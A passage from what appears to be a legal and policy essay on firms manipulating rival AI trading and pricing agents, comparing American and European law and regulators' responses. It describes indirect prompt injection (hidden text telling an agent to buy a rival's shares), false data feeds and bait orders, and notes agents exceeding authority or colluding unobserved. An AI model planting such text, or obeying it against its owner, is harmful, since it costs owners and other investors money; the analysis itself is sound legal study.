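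Harm spread thinly across many people produces few examples because hardly anyone has a reason to complain. Customers bought more than 8 million items at Nessie's prices in April 2018. If they had overpaid by 50 cents on each item, the total would have been over $4 million, but nobody would have sued over their own share. The victims may also be in a different market. In Shearer and Rauterberg's simulation, the losers included outside investors who held opposing positions in contracts tied to the benchmark. An agent trained to avoid hurting its trading partners would not take these investors into account.

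Rulings can also come too late to train on. The Nessie trial is due to start more than a decade after the FTC says Amazon began using the program, so an agent trained in 2015 on every decided case would have seen no ruling against the program. Regular retraining would help only with conduct after the first judgment.

Developers could instead give the agent a general standard, such as not profiting from a price it has distorted. This could cover new tactics and small losses, but every large purchase moves the price a little, so the agent would need to know how much distortion is too much. Someone at A could also periodically measure how the agent's trades or prices affect the whole market and look for patterns that don't show up in any single transaction. This would catch gradual harm sooner than a court would, provided that A wanted to find it.

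## Why similar acts get different labels, and proposals for a clearer rule

Developers can't train an agent to obey the law, and managers can't sensibly approve its tactics, without knowing which tactics are illegal. When Firm A steers Firm B's agent, whether the tactic is legal often depends on details that make no difference to B. In each of the following comparisons, B loses $2,000 and only one detail changes.

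### Changing one detail at a time

A can send the same false message through different channels. Suppose it wants B's agent to think that large buyers are waiting for copper futures. If A places big bids that it intends to cancel, it violates the American spoofing ban even if the price never moves. If A makes the claim on a trading forum, the spoofing ban doesn't apply, and the CFTC would have to show under Rule 180.1 that the claim was a material falsehood or tended to affect the price of copper. If A breaks into a news agency's account to post the claim, the break-in is a separate computer offence.

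Whether an order is false can depend entirely on what the firm placing it plans to do. Suppose firm A bids for shares and rival B's agent responds by raising its own bid. The order book looks the same whether A is willing to buy or intends to cancel, so B's agent reacts the same way. A regulator can call the bid deceptive if A planned to cancel it, but if A was willing to buy, the regulator has to argue that A's motive makes a real bid unlawful.

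A can also choose between giving B's agent false evidence and giving it an instruction. Suppose shares in a small company trade at $3.00, and A wants B's agent to buy 20,000 of them from A at $3.10. A could invent a report that the company has won a large contract, which is a lie and fits fraud law well. Or A could hide a bare instruction to buy the shares, which contains no factual claim. The instruction interferes with B's agent more directly, but an American prosecutor would find it harder to classify.

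Whether the overpayment affects a public price can depend on where B's agent buys the 20,000 shares. In a private deal, the quoted price can stay at $3.00. On an exchange, the agent's order may push up the quote, and other investors may then pay too much. A regulator can point to an artificial market price only in the exchange case.

A venue's rules can make placing an order an implied promise to trade. On an exchange that requires genuine orders, a trader who places a bid while planning to cancel it misrepresents its intentions. Judge Clarke's acquittal of the brothers who trapped the sandwich bots suggests that placing the same bid might imply no such promise on a blockchain market without terms of use.

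Finally, the product may not be a security. Suppose B's website buys used phones for $200 and sells them for $210, and its software raises both prices by $4 after each sale. A buys five phones, one at a time, which raises the price B pays to $220. A then sells B 100 phones in one batch for $2,000 more than B would have paid at the start. This is much like the trick the Norwegian day traders used on Timber Hill. If A had traded shares, it might have been market manipulation under section 9(a)(2), but that section doesn't cover phones.

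### The four cases and the four labels

The table gives the probable result under American law. It lists bait orders twice because the result depends heavily on whether A is willing to trade.

| Case | Market manipulation | Fraud | Computer misuse | Ordinary competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Doubtful: text is not a trade and may move no price | Doubtful: a bare instruction asserts nothing | Doubtful: A never enters B's system | Unlikely: no business custom allows it |
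| False feed | Likely if B trades securities or futures: A lied to cause a trade | Likely if A wants B's money: the report is false | Unlikely, unless A breaks into the source | Unlikely: competing doesn't excuse lying |
| Bait order that A will cancel | Likely: it shows false demand | Likely where the exchange requires genuine orders | Unlikely: the exchange invites orders | Unlikely: it misleads the whole market |
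| Bait order that A will honour | Doubtful: the case rests on motive | Unlikely: A is willing to trade | Unlikely: the exchange invites orders | Doubtful: some traders accept it, but regulators object |
| Price lure | Unlikely: the rules rarely cover ordinary goods | Unlikely: the offer is real | Unlikely: the price is public | Likely, though the Nessie case may set a limit |

Planted text has the least satisfactory result. Hardly anyone would defend it as fair competition, but none of the three prohibitions clearly covers it.

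European law changes that row most. Britain's Computer Misuse Act probably covers a hidden instruction aimed at B's agent, and Germany's computer fraud law may cover one that costs B money. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation is also stricter about bait orders that A will honour, as the Norwegian judges' reading of the earlier ban suggests.

### Why no law addresses steering itself

Liability under manipulation law depends on a distorted price or a deceptive trade, because that law protects everyone who relies on the market. Under fraud law, it depends on a false statement. Under computer misuse law, it depends on whether someone had permission to use a system or damaged it. Under competition law, it depends mostly on market power and on whether a firm's methods go beyond offering a better deal. B's real complaint is that A steered B's agent against B's interests, which a court applying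 these laws would consider only indirectly.

There is a good reason for this, since a law against steering a rival to its disadvantage would ban discounts. Firms constantly influence each other's decisions, usually to the other firm's disadvantage. When a shop cuts its price, for example, its rival must either cut its own price or lose customers, and both cost it money.

Legislators could also assume that a person would make the final decision. Someone who reads "buy 20,000 of our shares" on a competitor's website can ignore it, so legislators had little reason to prohibit writing it. A wrongdoer generally has to lie, threaten or steal to take money from a person, and the law already prohibits all three.

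The interests of the agent's owner can also be hard to identify. A seller whose software follows a rival's price upwards may earn more while its customers pay higher prices. A law that protected only the owner would leave out the customers who lost money.

Germany's computer fraud offence comes closest to addressing B's complaint, but the word "unauthorised" does not settle the hardest question, which is when a competitor needs permission to influence another firm's software.

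### Four possible rules

Lawmakers could ban knowingly giving false inputs to another firm's software. The ban would cover false feeds and spoofed bids, whether or not a public price moved, but not a hidden instruction that contains no false information. It would also outlaw a sensible defence in which a bank stores invented customer records on its network to detect thieves' software. An exception for false inputs given to software that has no right to the data would protect the bank, but it might also protect shops that show decoy prices to competitors' bots.

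A ban on covert instructions to another firm's agent would cover planted text, but it could also catch legitimate instructions. For example, a shop might put an instruction in a page's code, where shoppers won't see it, to tell visiting agents to check that an item is in stock. The ban would not cover false reports, which changed the decisions of Wang and Saxena's small agent far more often than planted instructions did. Instructions are also easy to reword as reports, since A could replace "sell these shares" with "careful investors are selling these shares".

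In a related academic proposal, Khanna would amend the CFAA so that "exceeds authorized access" covers compelling an authorised system to act outside the objectives its user approved. That fits an agent whose task is to research companies but which sends out B's client list. It fits a bad trade less well, because if B told its agent to buy promising shares, buying A's overpriced ones is arguably still within the objective. The amendment would also have to make clear that the offender is the person who planted the text, not B, whose agent carried out the act.

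Another possible rule would prohibit any act whose only purpose is to trigger a reaction from a rival's software. It could cover bait orders that A will honour, which the other bans would not. But it would also prohibit a trader from buying one share to confirm a flaw in a market maker's software before reporting it, because the only purpose of the purchase is to see the reaction. One of the dissenting Norwegian judges thought that traders who find such flaws should report them.

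The rule would also leave out a trader who wants five shares as an investment and buys them one at a time to raise B's quotes. Replacing "only purpose" with "main purpose" would cover that trader, but it might also make it illegal for a firm to raise its price mainly because it expects rivals to follow. If a learning agent chose the tactic, perhaps nobody had any purpose.

The simplest rule would leave every loss with whoever deployed the agent, in this case B. This would give B a reason to fix flaws that are cheap to fix. But if B checked a report against several sources and still acted on a good forgery, it would bear the same loss as a firm that checked nothing. The rule also would not protect an investor who has no agent and buys shares at a price that B's misled agent has pushed up.

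Khanna suggests a milder duty for deployers to take reasonable precautions against indirect prompt injection. He compares this to SQL injection, over which the FTC settled with the clothing company Guess in 2003 because it had not protected its customers adequately. Such a duty could help B's customers if B's carelessness lost their money, and B could still sue A. But it is hard to decide which precautions are reasonable, and Khanna quotes OpenAI's view that nobody is likely ever to solve prompt injection completely.

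The bans on false inputs and covert instructions work best together. Lawmakers could limit both to inputs meant to make an agent act against its owner's wishes, with an exception for defending one's own systems. The bans would then cover planted text and false feeds but not real prices. Market rules would still govern bait orders that the firm placing them will honour, which seems right while judges disagree about them.

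### Lin's proposals for enforcement

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, would rely more on enforcement than on a new offence. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, he wants the SEC and the Justice Department to seek heavier penalties when asset managers, brokerages and similar firms commit AI-related misconduct. Firms that had tried to prevent the misconduct would receive leniency. His model is the "culpability score" in federal sentencing guidelines, which rises with aggravating factors and falls if a company has a strong compliance programme.

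Some scholars object that regulating through individual cases leaves firms uncertain and can penalize some more harshly than others. Lin accepts that regulators should also publish clear guidance. Without it, heavier penalties would not help much with the cases in the table. A longer possible sentence would not have helped prosecutors in the sandwich-bot case, for example, because they could not prove a material misrepresentation.

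Lin's idea for stress tests is more useful. Regulators already test whether financial institutions could survive an economic shock, and he suggests also testing how they would react to inaccurate data created by AI. Such a test could show which firms' agents trade on a single false report, and regulators could run it without first deciding who would be to blame.

He also recommends encouraging individual investors to hold diversified investments for the long term. That limits the harm from manipulation of any one share, but it doesn't help a market maker, whose business is to keep trading.

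### Official statements in Europe

*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, is the closest official discussion of the problem. It describes how an attacker can steer trading models by corrupting the data they use, without manipulating a price directly. The AFM suggests that regulators may need to reinterpret "any other behaviour" in Article 12 to cover poisoned datasets and misinformation.

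Under this interpretation, the bad data would still have to create a false or misleading signal and materially affect prices. A report that misled only B's agent and left the price unchanged would probably not be covered.

In one of the AFM's examples, from April 2025, an X account with about 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4%. It gained and then lost trillions of dollars in market value before the White House denied the claim. The AFM links the swing to trading models, though the price movement alone isn't enough to tell how many of the traders were machines.

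The AFM also proposes that every agent able to place, change, route or cancel orders have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. Any agent created by such an agent would have the same regulatory status. This would make clear who is responsible for A's agent, but not whether its bait orders are manipulation.

For algorithms that learn, the AFM wants firms to show that safeguards still work after retraining and to keep records of model versions, changes to the algorithm's objective and human interventions. The AFM is more cautious about regulating algorithms that detect a large investor's buying pattern and buy first. It worries that this will drive investors away from public markets but calls for further discussion, not a ban, which suggests that exploiting a predictable trader is hard to classify even when the victim is a pension fund.

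The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, concentrates on the firm that uses the algorithm. An investment firm remains "fully and solely responsible" for following the trading rules when it uses someone else's algorithm. It should consider new tests after retraining a model or replacing a data feed. The rules still apply if an algorithm chose an order's price, size or timing, even when a person approves each order.

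Firms must also set hard limits on order price and size that traders cannot override alone. Suppose B's limit blocks any purchase at more than 2% above the last price. Its agent could then pay no more than $3.06 for the $3.00 shares, and the planted text would cost B at most $1,200 instead of $2,000. ESMA describes the briefing as non-binding, but the regulations it explains are binding. Those regulations cover trading firms, so an online shop that uses a pricing agent has no such duty.

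The Bank of England is also running simulations of trading agents that focus on herding, in which many agents make the same trade at once, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Its Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets, according to the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Herding increases the effect of a false report, but agents can also herd without being deceived.

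Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*). She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to oversee everything an agent does, and said firms might need better systems of accountability.

*Technology Horizon Scan 2026* (2026), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), considers how emerging technologies might combine. According to a summary on Mondaq, one danger is that groups of agents could spoof or collude without human involvement and that current monitoring could fail to recognise it. The FCA presents the scan as neither a prediction nor regulatory guidance.

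The FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* argues that legislation will never keep up with technology. The FCA is exploring its own AI agents to speed up the monitoring of wholesale markets, where it receives a billion rows of data a day. Faster monitoring should help with suspicious orders, but it would be less useful against planted text, because trading data would show B's purchase and not the web page that caused it.

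### Official statements in the United States

American regulators have mostly emphasised that existing rules apply to AI. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, published Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which lists risks from AI agents. The list includes agents that exceed their authority and badly designed rewards that lead agents to harm investors or markets, but not outsiders who deliberately steer an agent. Ruppert adds that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology-neutral and that his post creates no new requirements.

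CFTC staff took a similar position in a December 2024 advisory, which reminded firms that existing law covers their use of AI. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, points out that the advisory did not explain how rules that require intent apply to an autonomous agent. The lawyers expect the uncertainty to last until the CFTC issues further guidance or brings cases that settle the question.

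On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) led a letter from seven House Democrats to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. They asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk that retail customers' agents would act on manipulated information, prompt injections or social media rumours, and whether it needed new powers from Congress. They requested answers by 31 July.

The lawmakers' questions about legal responsibility cover brokers and AI developers, but not the person who plants the text. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* describes the letter as the kind of request Congress uses to build a record before deciding whether new rules are needed.

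### What exchange rules and contracts can settle

Exchanges can resolve some of the doubtful cases without legislation. An exchange could require each user to promise all the others that its orders are genuine. It could also state whether a trader may buy single shares just to move a market maker's quotes. A trader who broke such a rule could no longer argue that everyone accepted the tactic.

An exchange can also make a tactic unprofitable. In the earlier spoofing example, A cancelled bids for 4,500 shares and gained about $16. A fee of half a cent for each cancelled share would have cost A $22.50. But honest market makers cancel orders constantly, so they would pay the fee too and probably widen the gap between their buying and selling prices.

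Marketplaces for goods can similarly ban sellers from cancelling sales without a good reason and require them to state how many units they have. B's software could then ignore a cheap offer of a single unit.

A contract with a data supplier can cover some altered inputs. B could require the supplier to deliver figures unchanged, keep a record of any commentary it adds and pay for losses if it breaks these terms. This would make it harder for a competitor to carry out Lee and Park's attack through an intermediary, but the contract wouldn't bind a stranger who posts a false report on a forum.

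The terms of A's website don't protect B, because A writes them. A could add a clause making owners bear the risk if their visiting agents follow any instructions on the site. A court might refuse to enforce such a surprising clause, but B would have to litigate to get that ruling.

Brokers' contracts already leave trading losses with the customer. LexBlog notes that Robinhood's wording suggests customers are also responsible if their agents break the law. But a contract can't stop a regulator from pursuing the broker. In the EU, ESMA says trading firms may divide the practical work by contract but cannot transfer their regulatory responsibility.

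Spending limits may protect customers better than any of these clauses. Finder reports that Coinbase's users can set strict limits on what an agent trades and spends, which the company compares to handing over a gift card. If an agent can spend only $500, a planted instruction can't make it overpay by more than that.

These arrangements protect only the people who can agree to them. Shoppers who pay more because one store's software followed another's price have no contract with either store about how it sets prices. Any rule that protects these shoppers would have to come from legislation or the courts.
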